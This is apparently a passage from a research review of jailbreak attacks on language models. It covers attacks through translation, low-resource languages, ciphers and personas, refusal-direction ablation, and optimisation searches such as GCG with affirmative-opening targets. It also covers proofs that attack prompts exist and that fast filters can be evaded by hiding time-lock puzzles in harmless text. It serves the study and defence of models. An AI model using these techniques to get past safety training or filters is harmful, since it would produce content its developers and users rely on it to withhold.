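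The same study shows that an attack can quickly turn from instruction indirection into completion compliance. The share of documents the model translated rose from about 8% to 29% when it had first summarised the document. Having complied once, the model tended to continue complying. Doing two tasks in a row does not explain the increase, because starting with a translation sometimes made the model less willing to do the next task.

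Newer models have the same weakness. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave nine models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, nine ordinary tasks to perform on 1,357 harmful passages. The models differed greatly. For each passage, Alibaba's Qwen3 gave harmful responses on an average of 3.9 of the nine tasks, while Llama 3 did so on only 0.18.

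Translation, the best-guarded task in 2023, was now among the worst-guarded, with harmful output for 51% of passages on average. This reversal could come partly or entirely from a difference in measurement rather than a change in safety training. Fu and colleagues counted how often the model carried out the task, while Chu and colleagues counted how often a classifier found the output harmful. A faithful translation keeps everything harmful in the original, but a summary may leave some of it out.

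Both studies also measure something milder than a typical jailbreak, because the user already has the harmful text and a translation of it reveals little new. Still, Chu and colleagues found that models produced far fewer harmful responses when told to check the material for safety first. The models could apparently recognise the harm but did not check for it during an ordinary task. This supports the survey's idea that instructions draw the model's attention away from harmful intent.

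*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) tested output constraints by comparing multiple-choice and open-ended questions on two open models with eight billion weights each. It reports that requiring a single-letter answer suppresses refusal.

### Languages

A researcher can translate a request to keep its meaning while varying how much safety training covers its language. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023) reports that machine-translating harmful English requests into poorly represented languages raised the chance of getting past GPT-4's safeguards from under 1% to 79%. The 79% includes every request that got through in at least one of several languages, so it overstates the risk from a single translation.

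Attacks translated into well-represented languages succeeded less than 15% of the time, according to the review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026). If translation worked simply by disguising the English words, these languages should have served almost as well as those with little available text. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023) also found that the average rate of unsafe responses rose from about 11% to 55% as the amount of available text in a language fell.

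But languages with little safety data also have little pretraining data, so we can't tell from the trend alone whether the model lacks practice at refusing in a language or understands it badly. Multilingual safety training is a more direct test. As the previous section described, it helped least in the languages that needed it most, so a lack of safety data is probably only part of the problem.

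The gap persists in models released after 2023. In a test of 12 Indic languages described in the 2026 review, safety was again lower in languages with less available data. In the same test, requiring a rigid output format led to more refusals but did not prevent jailbreaks, so counting refusals would have overstated safety.

### Ciphers

Cipher experiments show most clearly that an attack's name can be misleading. In *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe*, Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023) combined a code, an instruction to converse in that code, and three sample exchanges in which an assistant complied with harmful requests. They also tested a version that told the model to communicate in code but was written entirely in plain language.

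The table gives the share of unsafe responses from GPT-4 to 199 English questions about crime. In the right-hand column, harmless sample exchanges replace the harmful ones.

| Form of the prompt | Harmful sample exchanges | Harmless sample exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Caesar cipher (each letter shifted by three) | 73.4% | 25.6% |
| Morse code | 55.3% | 39.7% |
| ASCII (a number for each character) | 68.3% | 2.0% |
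| Plain language, with an instruction to use code | 70.9% | 1.0% |

Without any of the three ingredients, GPT-4 gave no unsafe responses. When the prompt included only harmful sample exchanges, in plain language and with no instruction about codes, 1.0% of its responses were unsafe.

The "cipher attack" in the bottom row used no cipher, yet it did about as well as real cipher attacks. Its success rate fell to 1.0% without the instruction and to 3.0% without the sample exchanges. It therefore relied on both instruction following and in-context learning, abilities that belong to two other classes.

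When harmless samples replaced the harmful ones, many unsafe responses remained with Caesar and Morse, but almost none with ASCII. The code itself therefore seems to matter for Caesar and Morse. From the left-hand column alone, it would appear to matter equally in all three cases.

Other results show that the model must be able to read the code. GPT-3.5 Turbo produced no sensible responses in Morse or Caesar, and a letter code that Yuan and colleagues invented, which could not have appeared in pretraining data, failed even with more than ten examples. But reading the code is not enough for the attack to succeed, since Claude 2 gave sensible responses in ASCII 96% of the time and none of them was unsafe. Its safety training may have carried over to ASCII, or something else may have protected it.

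### Personas

The best-known figures for persona attacks come from *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation* (Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues, 2023), which used one question for each of 43 prohibited subjects. For each question, GPT-4 invented five characters willing to help and wrote three prompts per character. Each target model answered every prompt three times, giving 1,935 responses per model.

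| Target | Harmful responses without a persona | With a persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.23% | 42.48% |
| Claude 2 | 1.40% | 61.03% |
| Vicuna-33B | 0.23% | 35.92% |

In a check against 300 human labels, the judge missed about a third of the harmful responses, so the true rates were probably higher.

The rise is real, but it does not measure how well personas defeat refusals. Some of the questions sound harmless on their own, so the persona adds the harmful intent as well as the disguise. For example, one question asks how a person might spread their perspective widely, and its persona is an aggressive propagandist. Without the persona, GPT-4 could give a helpful, safe answer, which would count towards the low baseline even though the model had refused nothing. A fairer baseline would state the same intent in a plain request, which GPT-4 might well have refused.

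This may also help to explain why the attack did best on subjects such as xenophobia, where a hateful character only has to voice opinions. Across the three models, 96% of responses on xenophobia were harmful, compared with an average of 46% across all subjects.

For GPT-4 and Vicuna, the two conditions also differed in the system prompt, which contained the persona in one and was empty in the baseline. Models may give more weight to instructions there. Claude 2 had no system prompt at the time and received the persona in the user's message, yet it gave the most harmful responses of the three, so placement cannot be the whole explanation. Shah and colleagues would have needed to test a harmless persona in the same position to measure the effect of placement.

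### Changed decoding and further training

Experiments on model manipulation should be easier to interpret because the request stays the same. If a model refuses under its default settings and complies under others, the compliant response must already have been reasonably likely, so safety training had made it less likely but had not eliminated it. The result does not identify any trained ability as the cause.

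Decoding experiments also need a control that gives the default settings the same total number of attempts. An attacker who tries many settings gets many responses, and repetition alone can be enough to get past a model's refusals, as the first section described.

The natural control for fine-tuning is the same amount of training on harmless data. Harmless data can also weaken refusals, so part of the damage may come from further training of any kind. Only the difference between the two conditions reflects what the harmful examples taught the model. After comparing their 32 models, Li and colleagues warn that developers' own post-training and distillation, in which a model learns to imitate another model's outputs, may also systematically erode safety.

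### A direction for refusal

Experiments on prompts can show which ingredient matters, but not what it does inside the model. One way to look is through the refusal direction mentioned in the first section. To find it, Arditi and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared a model's activations on different kinds of prompts and took the difference between the averages. A common version of the calculation is:

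$$r=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{R}}h(x)\;-\;\frac{1}{|\mathcal{N}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{N}}h(x)$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ is a set of prompts that the model refuses, $\mathcal{N}$ is a set that it answers, and $h(x)$ is the list of activations at one point in the network for prompt $x$. Real models have thousands of activations at each point, but this example uses two. If the average is (5, 2) for refused prompts and (1, 2) for answered ones, then $r$ is (4, 0). Refusal in this toy model depends only on the first number.

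Arditi and colleagues then deleted the part of the activations that lay along this direction, and chat models that had refused almost all of 100 harmful requests began to give unsafe answers. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. The researchers conclude that the direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal.

The experiment manipulated the signal directly, so it provides much stronger evidence than a correlation would. It showed that turning down this signal can jailbreak a model, which suggests that every jailbreak could work this way. It did not show that stories, ciphers and sample exchanges all turn down the same signal.

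Later work also makes this account more complicated. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Wollschläger and colleagues found in 2025 that whole families of directions can control refusal. In the same year, Zhao and colleagues found causal evidence that a model can represent a request as harmful without refusing it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found that the directions differed. But steering models along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The study attributes this to a core that all the refusals share, plus features specific to each kind that shape the style of the refusal.

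### Do different attacks leave the same trace?

Two studies from 2024 examined jailbreaks themselves and reached opposite conclusions. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) applied 25 types of jailbreak to 352 harmful requests on four open models. For each effective type, they averaged the difference in activations between requests with and without the jailbreak. They then subtracted this average, the "jailbreak vector", from the model's activations while it processed previously successful jailbreaks of the same type and of other types.

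Subtracting a vector taken from one type of attack also worked against other types. The success rate fell from 100% to an average of between 0% and 14%, depending on the vector and the model. Subtracting a random vector of the same size left it between 57% and 71%. Vectors from attacks that exploit competing objectives stopped attacks that exploit mismatched generalization, and vice versa. Even a vector from optimised strings that look like nonsense stopped attacks written in ordinary language. Ball and colleagues conclude that the attacks share a component.

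That conclusion is reasonable, but the same remedy can work on attacks with different causes. If subtracting a vector strengthens refusal, it will stop an attack regardless of how the attack weakened refusal. The study looked for a common cause in how the model perceives harm. Most of the effective jailbreaks lowered the harmfulness signal at the end of the prompt, but the ones that lowered it most were not the most successful. One persona attack succeeded on 97% of requests to a Qwen model, though it lowered the signal comparatively little. The experiment also left out many-shot prompts and the Base64 and ROT13 encodings, which are among the attacks most likely to work differently.

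Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, found much less in common between attack methods. They collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts using 35 methods and trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to predict which attempts would succeed. When the training data included every type of attack, the probes were right at least 70% of the time on all five models and more than 80% on three of them, compared with 50% for guessing.

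The researchers then left each of the ten most successful methods out of the training data in turn. Accuracy on the missing method usually averaged below 70% and often fell below chance. The exception was a Mistral model with little safety training. Kirch and colleagues take this as evidence that different attacks rely on different internal features.

The poor transfer could also be a result of how the probe works. Some methods succeeded far more often than others, so a probe could predict success quite well just by identifying the method. It might then misclassify a new method as a familiar one that usually fails, and so score worse than guessing. In that case, the poor transfer would be weak evidence about how the attacks work.

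Kirch and colleagues tested whether the features affect behaviour. Shifting activations in the direction a probe associated with success nearly doubled the rate of harmful responses, and shifting them in the opposite direction reduced it. This makes it unlikely that the probes had learned only to tell methods apart. But the test used plain harmful requests, so it shows that the features can influence compliance in general, not that each attack uses its own features.

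### Explaining one jailbreak at a time

An average over many prompts can hide differences between them. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) therefore introduces LOCA, a method for explaining individual jailbreaks. It starts with a plain request that the model refuses and a jailbreak version that succeeds. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, breaks the model's activations into features that people can often interpret, such as one that responds to questions about code.

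LOCA changes one feature at one token at a time, replacing its value from the jailbreak with its value from the plain request. It first makes the change that it estimates would bring the model's first token closest to the one the model produces for the plain request. It then recalculates and chooses the next change, until the model refuses. Llama 3.1 8B refused after about six changes on average, while earlier methods usually failed to make it refuse even after 20.

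In early layers, LOCA made most of its changes at the words and punctuation of the user's request. In the middle layers, it made more of them at the standard tokens that follow every request, such as those that mark the start of the assistant's turn. This suggests that the model first processes the attack's specific wording and then gathers the result at these shared tokens.

Kumar and Ahuja examined a prompt that told the model to act in a privileged "Developer Mode". They restored refusal by strengthening a middle-layer feature that responds to harmful requests and weakening another in the same layer that responds to harmless questions about writing code. The prompt had apparently made the request seem less harmful and more like ordinary programming. If so, the jailbreak had two causes, and neither closely matches playing a character, which is how a reader would probably classify the prompt.

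The explanation has gaps, however. In an early layer, the last change needed to restore refusal strengthened a feature associated with harmless questions, the opposite of what one would expect. Kumar and Ahuja think they probably misinterpreted that feature. LOCA also uses the first token as a stand-in for the whole response, but a model can begin with a refusal and then comply. The sample contained only jailbreaks that had worked, so it did not represent all types of attack equally. The main results do not compare one class with another.

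### Separate causes or a shared one

The evidence fits a middle position better than either extreme. Attacks seem to reach the model in different ways, through examples, unfamiliar languages or distracting tasks, and then interfere with the same refusal process. That would explain why jailbreak vectors transfer between attacks that depend on different elements, and why LOCA makes its early changes in the wording and many of its later ones in the standard tokens.

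This is still a hypothesis. The internal experiments used open models, so they cannot show whether the largest commercial models work the same way. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) also claims that this mechanism is the same across types of harm. That does not settle whether the hypothesis is true, because a single mechanism for producing harmful text could be triggered in many ways.

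To separate the two readings, researchers would have to look for interventions that stop one class of attack and leave another alone. Imagine two attacks on the cookery assistant that each obtain a pancake recipe 60% of the time. One uses sample exchanges and the other a letter code. These invented results would settle the question for that assistant:

| Intervention | Success with sample exchanges | Success with a letter code |
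|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% |
| Weaken learning from examples in the prompt | 10% | 56% |
| Teach the assistant to refuse in the code | 57% | 12% |
| Strengthen the refusal signal | 8% | 9% |

The second and third rows would show that the attacks have separate causes, because each intervention stops only one of them. The fourth row would show that they also share a later step. If every intervention that stopped one attack also stopped the other, the case for separate classes would be much weaker. The experimenters would also have to check how often the assistant refuses permitted requests, such as one for a waffle recipe, because an assistant that refuses everything would resist both attacks.

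Researchers could already run a version of this experiment on open models by using LOCA on equal numbers of successful attacks from each class, then testing whether the changes that stopped one attack also stop the others. If the classes reflect causes, early-layer changes should transfer better within a class than between classes. In the middle layers, where the refusal signal seems to come together, class should affect transfer less.

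## Theory: writing an attack prompt as a search problem

The experiments in the previous section began with attacks that already worked. Lin and colleagues treat the task of finding such attacks as a search. In *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023) had framed model auditing in much the same way, as a search for an input and an output that together match some unwanted behaviour. In *Robustness in the age of LLMs*, a set of university lecture slides, Robey defines jailbreaking attacks as algorithms that search for prompts.

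### State space, search goal and search operation

Lin and colleagues explain their three parts by comparing them to depth-first search, a standard way of exploring a graph (a set of points, called nodes, joined by lines). In a maze, a program using depth-first search would follow one path to a dead end, back up to the last junction with an untried path, and follow that one.

| Part | In depth-first search | In the search for an attack prompt |
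|---|---|---|
| State space | All the nodes of the graph | All the candidate texts |
| Search goal | A node with a certain property | A prompt that gets past the refusals, or a proxy for this |
| Search operation | A step to the next node | A change that turns current candidates into new ones |

The candidates may be whole prompts or only suffixes, which are strings that the attacker adds to a fixed request. Lin and colleagues note that attackers usually search for one suffix that works with many requests. Many searches over whole prompts start from templates, which are known jailbreaks with a slot for the request, so they stay close to prompts that have worked before. The operation might swap one token, combine parts of two prompts or have an attacker model rewrite a prompt.

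Depth-first search on a finite graph eventually visits every node it can reach, so if it finishes without finding a goal node, none is reachable. A search for attack prompts, however, tries only a tiny fraction of the candidates, so a defender learns little from a failed search about whether a working prompt exists.

### The token-forcing loss

Robey's slides write the attacker's goal as a maximisation. In the notation used earlier for the attack success rate, it is:

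$$\max_{x}\;\Pr\left[J(q,y)=1\right],\qquad y\sim P(\cdot\mid x)$$

The attacker looks for the prompt $x$ that gives the best chance that the judge $J$ will count the target's response $y$ to the request $q$ as a success. This is hard to optimise, because the attacker has to generate whole responses and have each one judged. Many searches therefore use a simpler goal, which is to make the response begin with particular words, such as "Sure, here is". This is the affirmative-opening attack from the completion compliance class, turned into a score. The score is the token-forcing loss:

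$$L(s)=-\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log P(t_i\mid q,s,t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

Here $s$ is the suffix, $q$ is the request, and $t_1,\dots,t_m$ are the $m$ tokens of the desired opening. $P$ is the probability the target assigns to each of these tokens, given the request, the suffix and the earlier tokens of the opening. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole opening. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the minus sign means that a lower loss corresponds to a more likely opening. A loss of zero would mean that the target begins with those tokens with probability 1.

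Suppose the opening has two tokens. Without a suffix, the target gives the first token a probability of 0.001 and the second, given the first, a probability of 0.9. The opening therefore has a probability of 0.0009 and a loss of about 7.0. A suffix that raises the two token probabilities to 0.5 and 0.8 raises the opening's probability to 0.4 and cuts the loss to about 0.9. Nearly all of the original loss comes from the first token, so the search works mainly on the few tokens that safety training affects most.

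Lin and colleagues write that one such method, which they call AutoDAN-I, aims to "minimize the likelihood" of the target statements. This is backwards, because minimising the loss maximises the likelihood.

### The size of the space

Take a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the size of Llama 2's, and a suffix of 20 tokens. The number of possible suffixes is:

$$32{,}000^{20}\approx 1.3\times 10^{90}$$

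A computer that had checked a billion suffixes per second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than $10^{27}$ of them. But the difficulty of the search depends on how rare the working suffixes are and whether failed attempts help locate them. If one suffix in a million worked, random guessing would take about a million attempts on average, however many suffixes there were. Jones and colleagues describe the solutions to their version of the problem as sparse.

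Only a small part of the search space is one token swap away from any given suffix. A suffix has 20 positions, and each could hold any of 31,999 other tokens, so there are 639,980 possible swaps. Any suffix can be turned into a working one in at most 20 swaps, but the attacker doesn't know which swaps to make. Testing every possible swap at a hundredth of a second each would take almost two hours, just to choose one. Changing two tokens at once raises the number of options to about 195 billion.

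### Why gradients do not apply directly

A white-box attacker can try to shorten the search by using the gradient of the loss. With an image, the attacker can follow the gradient in small steps, but text doesn't allow this. A model turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, and the gradient shows how the loss would change if those numbers changed slightly. A small step usually doesn't reach another token's embedding, so the attacker has to jump farther, and the gradient may be a poor guide over that distance.

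Choosing a token swap by its gradient estimate can increase the loss. For example, let each token's embedding be a single number $x$, and let the loss be $(x-1)^2$. The current token is at 0, where the loss is 1 and the gradient is −2, and the two possible replacements are at 1 and 3. If the slope stayed the same, the loss would fall by 2 at the first and by 6 at the second, so the token at 3 ranks higher. But swapping to that token raises the loss to 4, while the token at 1 would lower it to 0, its minimum.

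Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a well-known 2023 method, therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist promising swaps. It then measures the real loss for candidates from the shortlist and keeps the best.

Lin and colleagues classify GCG, along with reinforcement learning, as a continuous search operation. This label is misleading because, as their own description shows, every candidate GCG tries is a string of whole tokens. GCG is a discrete search guided by gradients, which are continuous. Similarly, reinforcement learning adjusts the continuous weights of an attacker model, but that model still writes discrete text. "Continuous" would better describe an attack that alters the embeddings themselves, which the survey also lists and whose result nobody could type into a chatbot. Lin and colleagues may have meant "uses gradients". Distinguishing gradient use from continuity still matters,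 because gradient use determines who can run a search (GCG requires white-box access), while discreteness helps explain why searches get stuck.

### A search over 16 strings

Suppose a tester wants the cookery assistant to begin its response with "Pancakes" and may add two words to the end of a question. Each word must be "milk", "egg", "salt" or "jam", so there are 16 possible suffixes. The table gives an invented loss for each.

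| First word | then milk | then egg | then salt | then jam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| milk | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.1 | 5.5 |
| egg | 5.1 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 4.9 |
| salt | 5.8 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| jam | 4.8 | 0.4 | 3.9 | 4.2 |

The tester uses a greedy search, which checks all six single-word swaps at each step, makes the one that lowers the loss most, and stops when no swap lowers it. The search starts at "milk milk", with a loss of 6.0. The best first swap gives "milk salt" at 4.1, and the best second swap gives "egg salt" at 2.3. Every swap from "egg salt" raises the loss, so the search stops. The assistant now opens with "Pancakes" about 10% of the time, since $e^{-2.3}\approx 0.10$.

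The best suffix is "jam egg", at 0.4, which would produce the opening about 67% of the time. It differs from "egg salt" in both words. Changing one word at a time goes through either "jam salt" at 3.9 or "egg egg" at 4.6, and both are worse than "egg salt", so a greedy search won't take either route.

Now the tester starts again from "jam jam". One swap leads to "jam egg", and the search succeeds. Of the 16 starting points, seven lead to "jam egg" and nine lead to "egg salt". With three random starts, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1-(9/16)^3$, or about 82%.

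The tester could also have escaped by changing two words at once, sometimes accepting a worse suffix, or keeping several candidates at once. Checking all 16 would have been simplest in a space this small. With 20 positions and a full vocabulary, checking everything is impossible and trying every double swap is impractical, so restarts and similar methods matter much more.

### Direct goals and proxy goals

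Lin and colleagues distinguish direct goals, which measure whether the prompt produced prohibited content, from proxy goals, which measure something easier that should correlate with it. The token-forcing loss is a proxy, and so is a measure of how indirectly a prompt is worded, which many of the methods in the survey rely on.

A direct goal often gives the search less guidance than the loss does. In the toy search, for example, a judge might record a success only if the assistant opens with "Pancakes" more than half of the time. "Jam egg" would pass and the other 15 suffixes would fail. Every neighbour of "milk milk" would then have the same score as "milk milk" itself, so the search could not use the scores to choose between them. Under the loss, "milk salt" counted as an improvement before the search had found any suffix that succeeded.

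The danger of a proxy is that it can rank prompts wrongly. The chance of success with any prompt splits into two parts:

$$\Pr(\text{success})=\Pr(o)\Pr(\text{success}\mid o)+\Pr(\text{not } o)\Pr(\text{success}\mid\text{not } o)$$

Here $o$ is the event that the response begins with the desired words. The token-forcing loss depends only on $\Pr(o)$. In this invented example, three prompts try to get a forbidden pancake recipe from the assistant:

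| Prompt | Chance of the opening | Loss | Recipe after the opening | Recipe after any other opening | Overall chance of a recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0.2 | 10% | 0% | 8% |
| B | 30% | 1.2 | 90% | 10% | 34% |
| C | 2% | 3.9 | 90% | 60% | 61% |

The proxy ranks A first and C last, the reverse of the correct order. Prompt A makes the assistant say "Sure, here is a recipe" and then decline. Prompt C usually gets the recipe, but the response opens with different words. If the search continued to improve the loss, it would move further towards prompts like A.

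This mismatch probably grows when developers train models to recover from a compliant opening, as Qi and colleagues did. This training makes an answer less likely to follow the opening, but doesn't necessarily make the opening itself less likely. Proxies based on wording are also unreliable. Lin and colleagues note that the correlation between a prompt's complexity and its success varies considerably between models.

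Direct goals can also mislead a search, since the judge only approximates what the attacker wants. Lin and colleagues point out that a classifier carries biases from its training data that a search may exploit, and that larger classifiers are generally more accurate but slower. Trying more candidates also produces more false successes. If a judge wrongly passes 1% of harmless responses, about ten of every 1,000 useless prompts will be counted as successes.

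### When a prompt can elicit any behaviour

A search can succeed only if a working prompt exists. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, one exists for any behaviour that training has made rare but not removed.

They treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text:

$$P=\alpha P_-+(1-\alpha)P_+$$

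$P_-$ behaves badly and $P_+$ behaves well. The weight $\alpha$ is the share of the bad source before the model has read any prompt, and it may be tiny. The theorem also assumes that every sentence has a true behaviour score between −1 and +1, and that the bad source's average score is at most some negative number $\gamma$, whatever prompt comes first. Finally, the two sources must remain distinguishable, meaning that when the text so far comes from $P_-$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their probabilities for the next sentence must be greater on average than a fixed amount $\beta$.

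Under these assumptions, some prompt brings the model's average score below $\gamma+\epsilon$, for any small positive $\epsilon$. The number of sentences it needs is at most about:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha}+\log\frac{1}{\epsilon}+\log 4\right)$$

The proof works by changing the odds between the two sources. After a prompt $s$, they become:

$$\frac{\text{weight of bad source}}{\text{weight of good source}}=\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\times\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

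A sentence that the bad source is much more likely to write is evidence for that source, so the model shifts towards it. Each sentence sampled from $P_-$ multiplies the odds of the bad source by at least about $e^{\beta}$ on average.

Suppose that one part in a million of the cookery assistant behaves like a chef who gives pancake recipes to everyone, and that $\beta=2$. After seven sentences in that chef's style, the odds in favour of the chef are about $10^{-6}\times e^{14}$, or 1.2 to 1. After nine, they are about 66 to 1. Making the chef another million times rarer would add only about seven sentences, because the number of sentences needed depends on the logarithm of $\alpha$. This is a good reason to doubt that a behaviour is safe just because it is very rare.

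Wolf and colleagues extended the result to other settings. A fixed system prompt that encourages good behaviour doesn't prevent the attack, but the length of text the attacker needs grows in proportion to the length of the system prompt. In a conversation, the model's own refusals count as evidence for the good source, so the attacker has to write more. If the developer samples $n$ responses and shows only the best-behaved one, the attacker needs about $(\log n)/\beta$ more sentences.

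The theorem assumes that a distinct part of the model keeps behaving badly after any prompt. This requires much more than a nonzero probability of bad behaviour, since language models usually give some tiny probability to every string. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a prompt can produce any output with a nonzero probability, as is sometimes thought. Any model's output can be split mathematically into two parts, but nothing guarantees a split with the required property, and safety training might conceivably remove it for some behaviours.

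The result also concerns only the next sentence, whereas a useful answer to a forbidden question may run to several pages. The proof constructs the prompt by sampling from $P_-$, which nobody can extract from a real model. As a substitute, Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B to be disagreeable and fed its text to the original chat model. Their fitted values predicted that the chat model would become disagreeable after about three sentences, which was close to what happened. The experiment supports the mechanism, but being disagreeable is milder than complying with the requests that models learn to refuse.

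They also estimated that $\beta$ was about five times larger in the chat model than in the version without safety training. From this, they conjecture that RLHF generally makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt.

The constructed prompts resemble many-shot jailbreaking, but Anil and colleagues found a power law for that attack, which is slower than the exponential shift in this theorem. One possible reason is that the two sources become harder to tell apart as the prompt grows, a case Wolf and colleagues treat separately.

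Research based on control theory, the mathematics of steering a system with inputs, addresses the same question without assuming a mixture. *Taming AI Bots* (2023) distinguishes sentences that a model could produce with some probability from those that a user can make it produce almost every time. It calls a model controllable only if every meaningful sentence is of the second kind. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) measured how far short prompts can steer a single token. On passages of Wikipedia text, a prompt of at most ten tokens could make the model output the correct next token more than 97% of the time. The 75 tokens that the model had ranked most likely were reachable at least 85% of the time, and some that it had ranked among the least likely were also reachable. An unlikely output may therefore still be reachable, though steering one token is far easier than steering a whole answer.

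### Prompts that a filter cannot recognise

A developer might try to catch working attack prompts with a filter, a separate program that inspects each prompt before it reaches the model. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for some models no efficient filter can do this.

Their main proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a set amount of computation to solve. Cryptographers have proposed puzzles based on squaring a number repeatedly, which seems impossible to speed up by doing several steps at once. Suppose an attacker locks a request for a pancake recipe in a puzzle that takes ten seconds to open. A filter limited to one second can't open it, but an assistant that can spend ten seconds on the prompt can open it and comply.

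The filter might still detect that the prompt contains a puzzle, so in the proof the attacker hides the puzzle in ordinary text. When a language model writes a harmless question, it picks its words using random numbers. The attacker replaces those random numbers with the digits of the puzzle. No fast program can tell these digits from random ones, so none can tell the resulting question from any other harmless question. The target can work backwards from the words to the digits and then solve the puzzle. This method requires a wide variety of harmless prompts, because a small set could not encode all the digits.

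The theorem applies only to filters that run much faster than the model. Ball, Gluch and colleagues defend this condition by arguing that a developer with an equally powerful filter could use it as the model, and would also have to make sure the filter was safe. Two variants almost entirely remove the speed condition, but they require the model to work with the attacker, either by sharing a secret key or by having a public key that the attacker uses. Another theorem covers filters that inspect responses, including some that run longer than the model. It applies when it is hard to tell whether a response is harmful, as with a complicated business plan.

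These results show that some model defeats every fast filter, not that every model does. Ball, Gluch and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their construction may be contrived, and no developer would deliberately train an assistant to obey instructions hidden in puzzles. They reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks. They conclude more broadly that safety can't come from filters outside the model, which is sound if "safety" means a guarantee against every possible model and prompt. Filters could still be useful in practice by stopping most of the attacks that people actually find.

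In a more ordinary case of the same weakness, a small, fast filter may be unable to read a cipher that the target model can. The gap in ability again creates the opening, but a developer can close this one by training the filter to read the cipher.

Wolf and colleagues prove that an attack prompt exists, and Ball, Gluch and colleagues prove that a defender may be unable to recognise one. Neither theorem establishes how hard it is to find an attack, so a real model could have many working prompts that are all very hard to find.

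### Why repeated attempts follow a power law

The simplest search repeats the same kind of attempt without using the results of earlier failures. The number of attempts it needs is easier to analyse. For a single request with a chance $p$ of success per attempt, the formula from the first section gives $(1-p)^n$ as the chance that all $n$ attempts fail, which shrinks exponentially as $n$ grows. Yet when researchers average over many requests, they often find a much slower decline that follows a power law. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains how both can be true.

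The explanation is that some requests are much harder than others. Suppose the success chances of different requests are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average chance that all $n$ attempts fail is then:

$$\int_0^1(1-p)^n\,dp=\frac{1}{n+1}$$

The table compares this with two other cases. In one, every request has the same 50% chance. In the other, the chances are spread evenly between 10% and 100%, so no request is very hard.

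| Attempts per request | Failures if every p = 0.5 | Failures if p is even over 0 to 1 | Failures if p is even over 0.1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 45% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.1% | 3.2% |
| 100 | practically 0 | 1.0% | 0.00003% |

In the middle case, the easy requests succeed early and the hard ones remain. After 99 attempts, 1% of the requests have still not succeeded, and their average chance of success on the next attempt is only about 1%. Each request still follows the exponential rule, but the average failure rate falls slowly because the remaining requests are increasingly hard.

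The last column shows that removing the hardest requests, those in the bottom tenth of the range, barely changes the result of a single attempt but makes the power law disappear. Schaeffer and colleagues prove more generally that, under some technical conditions, failures fall in proportion to $n^{-b}$ for large $n$ if and only if the density of requests with success chance $p$ behaves like $p^{\,b-1}$ near $p=0$. The even spread from 0 to 1 gives $b=1$.

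When $b$ is below 1, very hard requests are more common than in the even spread, and extra attempts help less. With $b=1$, an attacker has to double the number of attempts to halve the failures. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted exponents between about 0.26 and 0.49 to text attacks on six commercial models, so halving the failures there takes between 4 and 15 times as many attempts. Llama 3 8B showed no power law. Under the theory, this is because every request succeeded within the number of attempts allowed, so there was no group of very hard requests. The data don't quite match the theory's assumptions, because the attackers sent their attempts in batches and stopped at the first success, but Schaeffer and colleagues expect this to make little difference to their main argument.

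By the same reasoning, a tester can make a modest number of attempts at each request, estimate how the success chances are distributed, and predict the success rate for a much larger number of attempts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) does this with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves that includes the even spread as a special case.

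The forecast depends on the shape of the distribution near zero, where a tester has the least data. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) argues that the true curve is only approximately a power law. In its model, each request has a barrier that an attempt must get over, and barrier heights roughly follow a bell curve. Extremely hard requests are therefore rarer than a power law requires, so the exponent slowly rises as attempts accumulate. If Biroli is right, a tester who fits a fixed exponent to a few attempts will underestimate how often an attacker with many attempts succeeds.

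Biroli also disputes a report that the power law eventually gives way to an exponential. Any test set has a hardest request, and once there are enough attempts to overcome even that one, failures must fall exponentially, so the change may come from the limited number of requests and not from the model. Biroli's formula, fitted to 100 variations of each prompt, predicted results for up to 10,000. This is good support, but it comes from five open models with at most nine billion weights. In most of the tests, the variations were made by adding random noise to the embeddings, which an ordinary user couldn't do. In both accounts, the slow decline comes from differences between requests.

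### Is the framing too broad?

Almost anything a person does to find a jailbreak counts as search. Robey's slides present even a fixed role-play template as one solution to the maximisation problem, although a state space with only one member requires no search. Lin and colleagues describe manual trial and error as a way of approaching the same search problem. It is hard to imagine an attack that wouldn't fit this framing, so evidence could neither confirm nor refute it.

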